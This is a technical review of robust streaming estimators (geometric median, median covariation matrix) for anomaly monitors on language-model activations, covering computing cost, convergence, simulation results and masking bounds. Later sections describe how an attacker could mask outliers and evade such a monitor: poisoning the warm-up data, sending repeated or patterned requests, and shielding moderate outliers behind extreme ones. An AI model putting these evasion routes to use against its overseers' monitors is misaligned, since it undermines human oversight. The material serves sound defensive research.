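Godichon-Baggioni and Robin (2022) were the first to rebuild a covariance matrix from the median covariation matrix (MCM), in *A robust model-based clustering based on the geometric median*. They keep the MCM's eigenvectors and look for the variances that would have produced its eigenvalues. Guillot and colleagues do the same on a stream.

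Let δₖ be the eigenvalues of the MCM and λₖ the unknown eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Let U be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. A simulated normal observation then has the squared principal coordinates λₖUₖ². The pulls on the MCM must cancel on average, so for every k

E[(λₖUₖ² − δₖ) / √h] = 0,

where

h = Σₖ (δₖ − λₖUₖ²)² + Σ_{i≠j} λᵢλⱼUᵢ²Uⱼ².

Here √h is the Frobenius distance between the simulated observation's matrix and the MCM. The off-diagonal pulls from positive and negative values of U cancel, so there is no separate equation for them.

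The expectation has no simple formula, so Guillot and colleagues solve the equation with the Robbins–Monro method, which finds the zero of an average from random draws. For each simulated U, they update

λₖ ← λₖ − γ (λₖUₖ² − δₖ) / √h.

λₖ falls when the simulated square is larger than δₖ and rises when it is smaller. These changes average to zero when the λₖ equal the covariance eigenvalues. Real observations affect this stage only through δ, so an outlier cannot disrupt it directly.

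A weighted average of the successive λ values reduces the noise. The weights grow as a power of the logarithm of the step number, so that poor early values count for less. *Online and Offline Robust Multivariate Linear Regression* (Godichon-Baggioni, Robin and Sansonnet, 2024) uses the second power for a similar streaming estimator. With this power, the tenth value has about a ninth of the weight of the 1,000th.

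The recovered variances may still be too low. In *Robust estimation of the variance with STARRS*, Giorgi, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues give an example with 5,000 Gaussian observations and true variances of 2 and 1. The Robbins–Monro method returned 1.84 and 0.93. Of two alternatives that repeatedly process all the simulated draws, one returned 1.89 and 0.90 and the other 1.72 and 0.87. In three dimensions, with true variances of 1, 2 and 3, one run gave 0.85, 1.81 and 2.58. These are single runs, but every value is 6% to 15% too low, a larger shortfall than one would expect from 5,000 observations. In the two-dimensional example, the simulation starts from the MCM eigenvalues, which are smaller than the variances, so stopping too early is one plausible cause. A roughly equal shortfall in every direction would do little harm to a monitor that rescales its distances by their median, as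 Guillot and colleagues do.

The Gaussian assumption matters more, because the method simulates the standardised data, which requires knowing their distribution. Godichon-Baggioni and Robin also cover the Student distribution, which has heavier tails, but only with a known tail parameter. In one dimension, if the data follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and the simulation assumes a Gaussian, the recovered variance works out to only 43% of the true one, even with unlimited clean data.

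### The full cycle for one observation

For each new observation, the algorithm of Guillot and colleagues does the following:

1. Move the median towards the observation and update the averaged median.
2. Move the MCM towards the observation's matrix and update the averaged MCM.
3. Compute the eigenvectors Pⱼ and eigenvalues δⱼ of the averaged MCM.
4. Run some further simulation steps, starting from the previous λ, to adjust λ to the new δ.
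5. Score the observation by D² = Σⱼ ⟨x − m̄, Pⱼ⟩² / λⱼ, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product.

The sum in the last step is the squared Mahalanobis distance in principal coordinates, so no matrix has to be inverted. The algorithm updates the baseline with every observation, including those the monitor flags, so its resistance to outliers comes only from the short update steps. Excluding flagged observations would be a different method, with the added risk of rejecting legitimate new behaviour.

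Guillot and colleagues start the streaming computation by running the Weiszfeld algorithm on the first 500 observations. That is enough for their simulations, which have at most 100 dimensions, but too few for activations with 4,096 dimensions, because the monitor needs at least as many observations as dimensions before it can compute any score. The ordinary covariance matrix has the same requirement.

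### Batches and computing cost

The eigendecomposition in step 3 takes by far the most computation. Guillot and colleagues reduce its frequency with a batch version, which averages the unit-length pulls of s observations, takes a single step in the resulting direction, and computes one eigendecomposition for the whole batch. Because there are fewer steps, they multiply each step length by √s. The averaged pull is never longer than 1, so even a batch consisting entirely of outliers can move the estimate by at most one step length.

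The table gives the order of magnitude of each operation for d = 4,096, without constant factors.

| Operation | Growth with d | Size at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Median update | d | 4,096 |
| MCM update | d² | 17 million |
| Eigendecomposition | d³ | 69 billion |
| Eigendecomposition once per batch of 4,096, per observation | d² | 17 million |

As a rule of thumb, a language model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, or 16 billion for Llama-3-8B. Repeating the eigendecomposition at every token would therefore take over four times as much computation as running the model, even for a single layer. With batches of 4,096, the monitor's computation per token falls to around 1% of the model's, not counting the simulation.

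For the simulation, Guillot and colleagues give a cost of order d² per draw, because the formula for h contains a double sum. This is avoidable. The double sum equals (Σ λₖUₖ²)² − Σ (λₖUₖ²)², so h simplifies to

h = Σ δₖ² − 2 Σ δₖλₖUₖ² + (Σ λₖUₖ²)²,

which takes only about d operations. The number of draws per update then matters much less.

Large batches delay alarms because the batch version scores observations only after updating the baseline with the whole batch. A service that handles ten requests per second, with one observation per request, would take almost seven minutes to fill a batch of 4,096. To avoid the wait, an operator could score each request immediately against the baseline from the previous batch.

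Memory use grows as d². One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 134 MB at eight bytes per number, and the method needs three of them: the current MCM, its average and the eigenvectors. Monitoring all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take about 13 GB, close to the 16 GB that the model's weights take at two bytes each. Using four bytes per number would halve the monitor's memory use.

To reduce computation, Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni track only the q leading eigenvectors. Each update multiplies the current eigenvectors by the averaged MCM and makes them perpendicular again, which takes on the order of qd² operations. For q = 50, this is about 840 million operations, compared with 69 billion for the full decomposition. However, a full Mahalanobis distance also uses the directions in which normal data hardly vary. Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in such coordinates, so a monitor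 restricted to the leading directions might miss those signs.

Measured running times suggest that the updates are practical. With 1,000 observations in three dimensions, Cardot and colleagues found the streaming median about 30 times faster than an improved version of the offline Weiszfeld algorithm. The streaming algorithm also processed day-long records of 5,423 television viewers, with one number per second for each viewer, in under a minute, while the offline algorithm ran out of memory. Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni later computed the MCM for nearly the same set of viewers at one number per minute, or 1,440 dimensions, in about three minutes on a laptop.

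Both methods are available as free packages for the statistical programming language R. Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni published theirs as Gmedian, which covers the median, the MCM and robust principal components. Godichon-Baggioni, Robin and Giorgi (2026) released version 1.0 of *STARRS* on 29 July 2026. It adds the eigenvalue recovery and the batch version, and its manual, *Package ‘STARRS’* (2026), also lists clustering and mixture models. Language models mostly run in other software on graphics processors, so an operator would probably have to rewrite the updates, which take only a few lines of code.

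### What the convergence theorems cover

The theorems assume that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution that is not concentrated on a straight line. They also require that the data not cluster too densely around any single point, because the unit vector (x − h)/‖x − h‖ changes abruptly when h passes through a data point. In three or more dimensions, data with a reasonably smooth density meet this requirement.

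Under these conditions, Cardot, Cénac and Zitt prove that the streaming median converges to the true geometric median with probability 1. Its averaged version has the same limiting distribution as the median computed from the full stored dataset, so processing observations one at a time loses no accuracy in the long run. For Gaussian data with equal variance in thousands of directions, the limiting error is also almost the same as that of the mean, so a monitor would lose almost no accuracy by using the median on clean data of this kind.

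A limiting distribution does not reveal how many observations are enough. Cardot, Cénac and Godichon (2015), in *Online estimation of the geometric median in Hilbert spaces*, address this with a bound for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − p, the error of the averaged median is at most

(4/κ) (1/√n + 2/(3n)) ln(4/p),

where κ is the smallest curvature of the average distance at the median. The bound holds only once n is large enough, and with α = 2/3 the required n grows roughly as (1/(p ln(1/p)))⁶. For p = 1% this is about 100 million, multiplied by an unknown constant. The result confirms that the error shrinks as 1/√n, but an operator could not use it to decide how long to collect data.

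Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni prove that the MCM estimate converges with probability 1 and that its average squared error is at most a constant divided by n. This is harder to prove than for the median because the matrix update depends on an estimate of the centre that is still changing. They give the limiting distribution only for a known centre. Their theorems do not cover the covariance eigenvalues that the simulation recovers from the MCM.

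Their conditions also rule out point masses, which are values that occur with positive probability. Language model traffic can contain them, since an automated client that repeats one prompt produces practically the same activation each time. For the median, the theorems already allow point masses anywhere except at the median. Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni expect that a similar relaxation would work for the MCM. A repeated activation produces a matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue, which cannot equal an MCM that has many. Repeated prompts therefore probably do not prevent convergence.

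The estimates converge to the median and MCM of the whole stream, including outliers. If an attacker sends 1% of the traffic, more data bring the estimates closer to the values for that mixture rather than those for normal traffic alone. Because the steps are short, no single observation can move the estimates far, but an attacker who keeps sending 1% of the traffic also causes 1% of the steps.

Independence is doubtful in practice, because tokens from one conversation resemble each other, as do successive requests from one user. Cardot and colleagues acknowledge that their television data also violate the assumption, and they leave open under which kinds of dependence their theorems would still hold. Mild dependence would probably slow convergence without changing the limit, as it does for ordinary averages.

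Drift is a more serious problem, because it changes the median being estimated. The steps keep shrinking, and m̄ gives every past value of mₙ the same weight. If normal use changes abruptly after a million observations, m̄ needs at least another million to cover half the distance to the new centre, even if mₙ reaches it immediately. A constant step length and an average over only recent values would let the baseline follow such a change, but the estimates would never settle completely.

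## How did the online estimators perform on contaminated data?

In simulations with 5 to 1,000 dimensions, the online estimates stayed close to the normal data's true values at contamination levels that badly distorted the ordinary covariance. The estimators did best when the outliers were far away and scattered, and worst when the outliers had a strong pattern of their own. None of the experiments used model activations, and the experiments that counted how many outliers were missed used at most 100 dimensions.

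### How accurate is the estimated covariance?

Godichon-Baggioni and Robin simulated 5,000 Gaussian observations in five dimensions and replaced a growing share of them with outliers. In one series, the outliers were spread evenly over a cube reaching 20 units from the centre along each axis. In two others, they came from Student distributions centred on the inliers, which produce mostly moderate values and a few very large ones. The table compares the mean squared error of the covariance matrix rebuilt from the online median covariation matrix (MCM) with that of the ordinary covariance matrix.

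| Contamination | Cube, ordinary | Cube, robust | Student (2 degrees of freedom), ordinary | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 213 | 0.57 | 7.0 | 0.66 |
| 16% | about 2,000 | 3.4 | 331 | 2.5 |
| 28% | about 7,000 | 13.8 | about 9 million | 5.9 |
| 50% | about 20,000 | 109 | about 20,000 | 15.4 |

On clean data, the robust estimate is about four times less accurate than the ordinary one by this measure, a loss accepted in exchange for protection against contamination. At 5% contamination, the robust estimate has hardly deteriorated, while the ordinary estimate is useless when the contamination comes from the cube. The robust error then rises steeply, reaching 30 times its clean value at 28% contamination from the cube. That is still far below the ordinary error, but a monitor would be working with a badly distorted baseline.

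Processing the data one observation at a time increased the error only slightly. When 28% of the data came from the cube, the error was 13.8 with the online algorithm and 13.5 when the Weiszfeld algorithm computed the MCM from the stored dataset.

The robust method also helped when the inliers had heavy tails. For inliers from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ordinary covariance had an error of 19.8 without contamination, compared with 0.50 for the robust estimate. However, the step that recovers the eigenvalues used the correct distribution, which an operator would not know.

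### How many outliers does a monitor catch?

Guillot and colleagues also counted missed outliers and false alarms. They have revised and retitled their paper since posting it in January 2026, and the simulations differ between versions. In one version, they simulated streams of 10,000 observations in ten dimensions, with 100 streams for each setting. The inliers were Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring variables. The outliers were also Gaussian but had a shifted centre, a larger spread and stronger correlations. The contamination rate rose in steps to at least 40%.

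In the four scenarios, A to D, the outliers are progressively closer to the inliers. The table shows the outliers' average squared Mahalanobis distance from the true baseline. An inlier averages 10, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 18.3.

| Scenario | Part due to the shift | Part due to spread and correlation | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2,541 | 2,591 |
| B | 20 | 128 | 148 |
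| C | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 2 | 17 | 19 |

These averages follow from the paper's settings if the shift vector has length 1 and the spread parameter multiplies the variances. The formulas in the paper's main text differ on both points, but only this reading reproduces the reported divergences between inliers and outliers.

In scenario A, the robust monitor caught every outlier at contamination rates up to 30% and began to miss some beyond 35%. The error of the ordinary covariance matrix exceeded 100, while the norm of the true matrix is about 4. In scenario B, the robust monitor missed at most about 10% of the outliers, while masking persisted with the ordinary covariance. In scenario D, all methods missed many outliers, but masking doesn't explain most of those misses, because even the oracle, which scores each point with the true centre and covariance, missed more than half.

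Scenario A is an easy test for any robust method because its outliers are extremely far away. Almost all of that distance comes from their wide spread, whereas in the earlier shift example it came from a shared direction.

The robust monitor's false-alarm rate was below the intended 5%. Guillot and colleagues trace this to an overestimated covariance, which makes all distances too small. The effective threshold is therefore higher than the operator chose, and borderline outliers get through. Rescaling the distances by their median did not fully correct the problem. On clean data, the estimates can instead be too low. In an online example by Giorgi and colleagues, the recovered variances were 7% to 13% too low, much as in their offline examples.

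The estimates' errors also varied widely at first and stabilized after 1,000 to 2,000 observations. Since the monitor judges each event as it arrives, later improvements do not correct early mistakes. Guillot and colleagues attribute the misses above 35% contamination to this early phase, when outliers distort the starting estimate of the spread. In ten dimensions, 1,000 to 2,000 observations is 100 to 200 per dimension. At the same ratio, 4,096 dimensions would require roughly 400,000 to 800,000 observations, though nobody has shown that the requirement grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

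The batch version was about as accurate as the fully online one and about ten times faster. In this version of the paper, the runs with 100 dimensions measured only computing time.

### Which kinds of outlier escape?

Another version of the paper varies one property of the outliers at a time and adds two offline methods for comparison. One is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which detected the unusual Italian wines. The other is the orthogonalised Gnanadesikan–Kettenring estimator (OGK), which builds a covariance matrix from robust comparisons of pairs of variables.

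The shifted outliers matter most for masking. With the largest shift, 50, the online robust methods still detected outliers effectively up to about 35% contamination. With the ordinary covariance, the cap derived earlier puts the average distant outlier below the ten-dimensional threshold of 18.3 once contamination reaches about 11%. The robust estimators therefore tolerate roughly three times as much contamination in this low-dimensional case.

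Detection was weak when the outliers lay near the bulk of the data, and for two of the four kinds a better baseline could not have helped. Some outliers were concentrated near the centre, with a spread parameter as low as 0.01. Their distances are smaller than those of typical inliers, so a monitor that flags only large distances will miss them even with a perfect baseline. An automated client that sends thousands of nearly identical, quite typical requests might produce outliers of this kind.

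Differently correlated outliers are almost as hard to catch. Suppose ten variables have a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours in normal data and 0.95 in the outliers, with the variances unchanged. The outliers' average squared distance is about 6, lower than the inliers' average of 10, and around 6% of the outliers exceed the threshold, compared with 5% of inliers. A monitor could detect such a group by comparing the covariance of recent traffic with that of trusted data, but scoring events one at a time barely distinguishes the outliers from normal data.

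Outliers with a larger spread than the inliers are in principle the easiest to detect, because they stand out in many directions. But when their variance is only twice that of the inliers, their average squared distance in ten dimensions is 20, barely above the threshold.

Differences in misses or false alarms between the online method and MCD or OGK could come from the threshold as well as from the estimated baseline. Guillot and colleagues rescale the distances from their own method by the median, but apply the standard chi-square threshold to the other two. They explain that no single scaling factor would give the OGK distances the right shape, and that outliers contaminate the median of the MCD distances.

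### What does the server test add?

Guillot and colleagues also applied their method to three machines from the Server Machine Dataset, a public collection of server performance records with labelled anomalies. Each machine has about 23,000 to 28,000 observations of 38 variables. Unlike the simulated streams, these data contain real faults and need not be Gaussian.

However, the test is easier than live monitoring because Guillot and colleagues used the anomaly labels to calibrate the thresholds. This calibration can compensate for a baseline that makes all the scores too high or too low, which is the error that appeared in the simulations. An operator without labelled anomalies could not make that correction, and so could not use the detection rates on these machines to predict their own.

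They also removed strongly correlated variables before fitting, with a cut-off of 0.7. This makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate and invert, but it can discard useful evidence. If processor load and network traffic normally rise together, a rise in only one of them may be the clearest sign of a fault. A Mahalanobis distance can detect this change only if both variables remain in the data. Removing correlated coordinates from model activations could discard useful evidence in the same way.

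### Do the results hold in more dimensions?

Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni tested the MCM in 50 and 200 dimensions, with contamination of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Their inliers resemble random paths that start near zero and wander further away, so the variance rises from the first coordinate to the last. They measured how well each method recovered the plane defined by the two directions in which the inliers vary most. The error is 0 if the estimated plane matches the true one and 4 if the two are perpendicular.

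The table gives the median errors for samples of 200 observations with 20% contamination. The Student outliers have one degree of freedom, so they include extremely large values. The reversed outliers are random paths that run backwards, with the most variance in the first coordinates. Spherical principal component analysis (PCA) projects every observation onto a sphere before finding the main directions.

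| Method | Student, 50 dimensions | Student, 200 dimensions | Reversed, 50 dimensions | Reversed, 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covariance | 3.84 | 3.96 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Online MCM, capped steps | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| Offline MCM | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.174 | 0.181 |
| Spherical PCA | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| MCD | 0.025 | cannot run | 0.026 | cannot run |

The MCM was nearly as accurate with Student outliers as on clean data, where the online version's error was 0.021. Reversed outliers increased the error much more, from about 0.025 for the online version at 2% contamination to 0.09 at 10% and 0.26 at 20%. At 20%, every other robust method in the experiment was more accurate than the MCM.

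This is probably because the reversed outliers are not very far away. Their total variance is about twice that of the inliers, so they are typically only 1.4 times as far from the centre. The MCM limits the influence of distant points, so it gives little protection against points at moderate distances that all favour the same wrong directions.

Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni defend the result by arguing that the data may contain two populations and that MCD ignores one of them. That is a fair point if the goal is to describe the whole dataset. But an anomaly monitor should ignore the second population when fitting its baseline, so MCD behaved better for this purpose.

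The errors are almost the same in 50 and 200 dimensions. In both cases, though, one direction holds about 81% of the inlier variance and a second holds about 9%, so the result is little evidence of how the estimators would perform on activations whose variance is spread over thousands of directions.

A further experiment used 1,000 dimensions and 10% contamination from a Student distribution with two degrees of freedom. The online MCM recovered the three leading directions well, and after a few hundred observations, the method that updates them with little computation was almost as accurate as a full eigendecomposition. The error of ordinary PCA stayed high as more data arrived. This supports using the online MCM to find the main directions of contaminated data. None of these experiments measured accuracy in the directions with the smallest variances, where a small absolute error can greatly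 change a full Mahalanobis distance.

### What do the television records show?

The television data come from real viewers, and the company that collected them had noticed some atypical behaviour. But nobody labelled the unusual viewers, so neither analysis could count detections or misses.

In the 1,440-dimensional minute-by-minute records, Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni found that the two leading robust directions differed from the ordinary ones by 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 4. The first robust direction concentrated on minutes 1,000 to 1,200, while the first ordinary one covered minutes 600 to 1,200. The third and fourth directions looked much the same in both analyses. Outliers might explain the difference in the first two directions, but the MCM and the covariance can also have different directions on clean data that lack the required symmetry.

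The second-by-second records have 86,400 dimensions, the most in any of these experiments. Cardot and colleagues estimated only the centre for them. An MCM for these data would have about 7.5 billion entries and take up 60 GB at eight bytes each. The geometric median gave lower audience figures than the mean, which they attribute to its resistance to outliers and small perturbations, though they note that the data are also asymmetric. Asymmetry alone could explain the gap. Each viewer's record consists of zeros and ones, so if 30% of people watch at a given second, the mean is 0.3 and the ordinary median for that second is 0, even without outliers.

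### Could an attacker do more damage than the simulated outliers?

All the simulations draw outliers at random from a fixed distribution and at a steady rate. An attacker who understands the monitor can choose the timing and direction of the outliers. A stream of 10,000 observations with 5% contamination contains 500 outliers. If they all arrived among the first 1,000 observations, half of the warm-up data would be contaminated. The results with reversed outliers also suggest that an attacker would do better to send many moderately unusual requests with a common pattern than a few extreme ones.

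Researchers could run a test on model activations with existing methods. They could take activations from conversations that people have verified as safe, add activations from conversations built on one jailbreak template at rates from 0.1% to 1%, and fit both an ordinary and a robust baseline. They could then compare how many new conversations with the same template each monitor catches, using a baseline fitted without the additions as the reference.

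## How far can a small contaminated fraction still move the two estimators?

The geometric median and the median covariation matrix (MCM) both have a breakdown point of 50%, so outliers that make up less than half of the baseline cannot drive either estimate to infinity. But the error can still be large enough to hide an attack. In thousands of dimensions, 1% contamination is enough to cause such an error in the MCM.

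### What the breakdown point guarantees

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines an estimator's breakdown point as the smallest fraction of a sample's points that an adversary must replace, with any values they choose, to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

The geometric median has a 50% breakdown point because every point pulls on the estimate with the same strength. If the estimate is very far from the normal data, all the inliers lie in almost the same direction from it, so their pulls add up to nearly 1 − ε in that direction. The outliers can pull the other way with a total strength of at most ε, so the net pull is back toward the normal data whenever ε is below one half. The same argument works for the MCM in the space of matrices, and Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni deduce its breakdown point from the general result for geometric medians.

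No estimator of the centre that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above 50%. Davies and Gather illustrate this with the values 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the same three values increased by λ. As λ grows, such an estimator cannot distinguish the three genuine values from the other three.

They also show that a high breakdown point can mean little when an estimator does not have to shift with the data. In one example, they cap an ordinary regression slope at plus or minus n, the number of observations. The capped slope can never become infinite, so its breakdown point is 100%, but with a million observations it could still be wrong by about a million.

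### When does the flagging rule break down?

A monitor's operator cares less about the estimates than about the outliers the monitor misses. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) defines outliers as points in an "outlier region", which is determined by the model for the good observations. For Gaussian data, this region contains the points that a monitor with an exact baseline would flag. An actual monitor has to estimate the region from contaminated data.

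The masking breakdown point is the smallest fraction of outliers that can make an outlier identification rule miss an arbitrarily distant outlier. The swamping breakdown point is the smallest fraction that can make the rule treat an inlier as an arbitrarily extreme outlier. In *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules*, Becker and Gather (1997) extended the approach from one variable to many and studied how the breakdown points of the underlying estimators affect masking.

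Some outlier rules based on ideas from robust statistics still fail. *Halfspace depth* measures how central a point is by the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. *Discussion of "Multivariate quantiles and multiple-output regression quantiles"* (2010) reports that a few outliers can cause masking breakdown in a rule based on this measure. A likely reason is that outliers in a tight group count towards one another's depth, however far the group lies from the rest of the data.

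Rules based on the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which fits the baseline to h of the n observations, have a better guarantee. Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, prove this guarantee for a version of MCD that also handles ordered categories. If an adversary replaces fewer than n − h observations, the rule still flags any outlier that is extreme enough relative to the original data.

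Similarly, a monitor based on the MCM always scores a sufficiently distant point above the threshold when contamination is below 50%, because the MCM stays finite. The ordinary covariance matrix lacks this property because of the cap of (1 − ε)/ε derived earlier. How distant the point must be for the MCM remains open.

### The largest outlier that a rule can miss

Statisticians call this distance the *largest nonidentifiable outlier*. Schultze and Pawlitschko calculate it for exponentially distributed lifetimes in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*. Their rules divide the longest lifetime in the sample by an estimate of the typical lifetime and flag the longest lifetime if the ratio is too large. The worst case for these rules is when all the outliers have the same value.

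The table applies their formulas to 100 lifetimes, with a 5% chance of any false alarm in a clean sample. It gives the longest lifetime that each rule can be expected to miss, as a multiple of the true mean. The figures for the median-based rule use a large-sample approximation to its critical value.

| Outliers among 100 | Rule using the mean | Rule using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 8 |
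| 10 | 25 | 9 |
| 13 | 164 | 9 |
| 14 | no limit | 10 |

With 13 outliers, neither rule has broken down, but one can miss a lifetime 164 times the mean, while the other can miss lifetimes only up to about nine times the mean. The breakdown point does not measure this difference.

Schultze and Pawlitschko also prove a large-sample limit on masking. A rule with a robust scale estimate can miss outliers only up to the clean threshold multiplied by the largest factor by which the given contamination can inflate that estimate. The largest outlier that a monitor can miss therefore depends on the bias of its scale estimate.

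A high breakdown point does not control that bias. Becker and Gather (1998), in *The Maximum Asymptotic Bias of Outlier Identifiers*, found that using high-breakdown estimators is not enough to bound an outlier rule's worst-case bias. In *The Largest Nonidentifiable Outlier* (2000), they simulated how far out an outlier can lie before rules based on MCD and two other robust estimators detect it. There seem to be no such figures for the MCM.

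### The geometric median moves by about ε√d

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, prove that the error of the geometric median can grow with the square root of the dimension. In their example, the inliers have variance 0 in one direction and variance 1 in every other, and all the outliers sit at a single distant point along the zero-variance direction. If a fraction ε of the data in d dimensions are outliers, the geometric median moves towards them by at least a constant times ε√d.

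A balance of pulls gives the constant. Take Gaussian inliers with variance 1 in all d directions and outliers very far away along v. Suppose the median has moved a distance t along v. An inlier typically lies √d away from the true centre, nearly at right angles to v, so its distance from the median is about √(d + t²). On average, only t/√(d + t²) of its unit pull points back along v. The estimate comes to rest where

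(1 − ε) t / √(d + t²) = ε,

which gives

t = ε√d / √(1 − 2ε).

The error grows without limit as ε approaches one half, which matches the breakdown point. For ε = 1% and d = 4,096, the error is 0.65 standard deviations.

The dimension matters because distant inliers hold the median in place only weakly. In 4,096 dimensions, an inlier is 64 units away, so when the median moves by one unit, the inlier's direction and pull hardly change. The outliers, meanwhile, all pull in the same direction at full strength.

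Outliers do not have to be far away to have this effect. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that the ordinary mean can also be off by the order of ε√d even when all the obvious outliers are gone. The remaining outliers can lie 64 units from the centre, as inliers do, but all on the same side. By this measure, the geometric median is no better than deleting the distant points and averaging the rest.

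Much of this error is avoidable in principle. Lai and colleagues show that any estimator must make an error of at least a constant times ε, because contamination can make two Gaussians with slightly different means produce exactly the same mixture. For ε = 1%, their construction gives an unavoidable error of about 0.013 standard deviations in any number of dimensions, and the geometric median's error is about 50 times as large.

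Skewed data could also separate the median from the mean, but *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* (2025) shows that this distance falls as 1/√d, where d is the dimension, for a broad class of distributions in which each coordinate depends only on nearby ones. For 4,096 independent exponential coordinates with variance 1, the paper's formula gives a distance of about 0.016. A much larger gap in data of this kind would point to contamination.

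An error of 0.65 is harmless in a monitor that adds up squared deviations over all directions, because it raises the average score of an inlier by only 0.42, from 4,096. It would matter more in a monitor that checks only one direction. If that monitor were set to allow a 1% false alarm rate on the side away from the outliers, the error would raise the rate to almost 5%.

### The MCM inflates the variance by about εd

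No published formula seems to give the MCM's bias as a function of the dimension d. Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni state only that a tiny fraction of outliers can move the MCM, like the geometric median, by at most a constant times that fraction. The calculations below suggest that the constant is about d. They assume Gaussian inliers and unlimited data, and no experiment has tested them.

The MCM is a geometric median of matrices, so the same balance applies. An inlier at distance √d from the centre contributes a matrix (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ of norm d, which lies about d units from the MCM. Very distant outliers along v all pull towards greater variance in that direction. If the extra variance is s, the balance is

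(1 − ε) s / √(d² + s²) = ε,

so

s = εd / √(1 − 2ε).

The formula is the same as for the median, but with d in place of √d. For ε = 1% and d = 4,096, the extra variance is 41, which raises the total along v from 1 to about 42. Recovering the covariance eigenvalues by simulation does not remove this error, because that step treats the MCM as a description of clean data. It changes 42 to about 43.

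For outliers shifted by a moderate distance r, with the same scatter as the inliers, the extra variance is approximately

εd · r² / (d + r²).

When r is much smaller than √d, this is close to εr², the same as for the ordinary covariance. The MCM limits an outlier's influence only when the outlier's shift is comparable to the typical distance of normal points from the center, here 64. For smaller shifts, a monitor that uses the MCM behaves much like one that uses the ordinary covariance.

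The table continues the earlier example with 1% contamination and a threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Shift r | Added to D², ordinary | Added to D², MCM | Outliers flagged, ordinary | Outliers flagged, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| 30 | 89 | 105 | 8% | 12% |
| 50 | 95 | 148 | 10% | 23% |
| 70 | 97 | 206 | 10% | 46% |
| 100 | 98 | 327 | 10% | 89% |

With a clean baseline, the average outlier exceeds the threshold at a shift of about 15. With the MCM, it does so at about 70, and with the ordinary covariance it never does. The MCM therefore prevents complete masking, but only for shifts larger than a normal point's distance from the centre.

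The result depends strongly on the contamination fraction. The next table gives the shift at which the average outlier reaches the threshold.

| Contamination | Ordinary covariance | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5% | never | 35 |
| 1% | never | 70 |
| 2% | never | 120 |
| 5% | never | 210 |

At 0.1% contamination, masking is not a problem for either estimator. The MCM's advantage is clearest around 0.5%, where the ordinary covariance already masks outliers at any distance, while the shift needed for detection roughly doubles with the MCM.

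An attacker could mask more by using extreme outliers to protect less extreme ones. Contamination very far out along v adds the full 41 to the variance, which inflates the scale by √42, or about 6.5. The result by Schultze and Pawlitschko suggests multiplying the clean threshold by this factor, so a new point along v would go undetected up to about 95 standard deviations. The extreme outliers would trigger alarms themselves, but the algorithm of Guillot and colleagues also updates the baseline with flagged observations.

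Stricter thresholds make masking worse. Following Davies and Gather's 1993 paper, statisticians often choose the threshold so that a clean dataset rarely produces any false alarms. If the chance of any false alarm among a million events is set at 5%, the threshold in 4,096 dimensions is about 500 above the average normal score, compared with 213 in the example. The average outlier would then cross the threshold at a shift of about 22 with a clean baseline, and about 130 with the MCM at 1% contamination.

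### Repeated, scattered and bursty outliers

Outliers are masked most effectively when they are exact repeats. If an automated client sends one prompt so often that it makes up 1% of the baseline, all its activations coincide. They then pull in a single direction, which contains the point's entire deviation from the centre, including the part that would otherwise be random scatter. As a result, the MCM reduces the point's squared distance by a factor of about 42. A repeated prompt at the typical distance of 64 scores about 95, compared with 4,096 for a normal request, and would have to lie about 430 units from the centre to reach the threshold. The ordinary covariance does even worse, since a repeated point can never score above 99. An operator could easily avoid this problem by counting identical requests only once.

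Outliers that scatter in all directions do almost no harm. Their effect is spread evenly over the 4,096 directions, so 1% contamination inflates each variance by only about 1%. The outliers remain easy to detect, and the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Both effects match Guillot and colleagues' simulations with widely spread outliers. Good results against scattered outliers are therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attack that uses one template.

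When outliers arrive in bursts, the geometric median can be used in a different way. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) proposes taking the geometric median of several sample covariance matrices, each computed from a separate group of observations. With clean groups of 4,096 observations, these matrices lie about 64 units from the true covariance, whereas the matrix of a single observation lies about 4,096 units away. If a burst contaminated 1% of the groups, the extra variance would be at most about 0.65, rather than 41. If outliers made up a steady 1% of traffic, about 41 of them would fall into every group, leaving the median without a majority of clean groups.

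### Directions with little normal variance

Real data vary more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inliers, tr(Σ) the sum of their variances over all directions, and λ the variance along v. An inlier's matrix then has a norm of about tr(Σ), so distant outliers along v add roughly ε·tr(Σ) to the variance there. Relative to the normal variance in that direction, the inflation is

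ε · tr(Σ) / λ.

This approximation requires the total variance to be spread over many directions. If a few directions hold most of it, inliers differ more in their distance from the centre, and those close to it do more to keep the estimate from shifting, so the formula overstates the bias.

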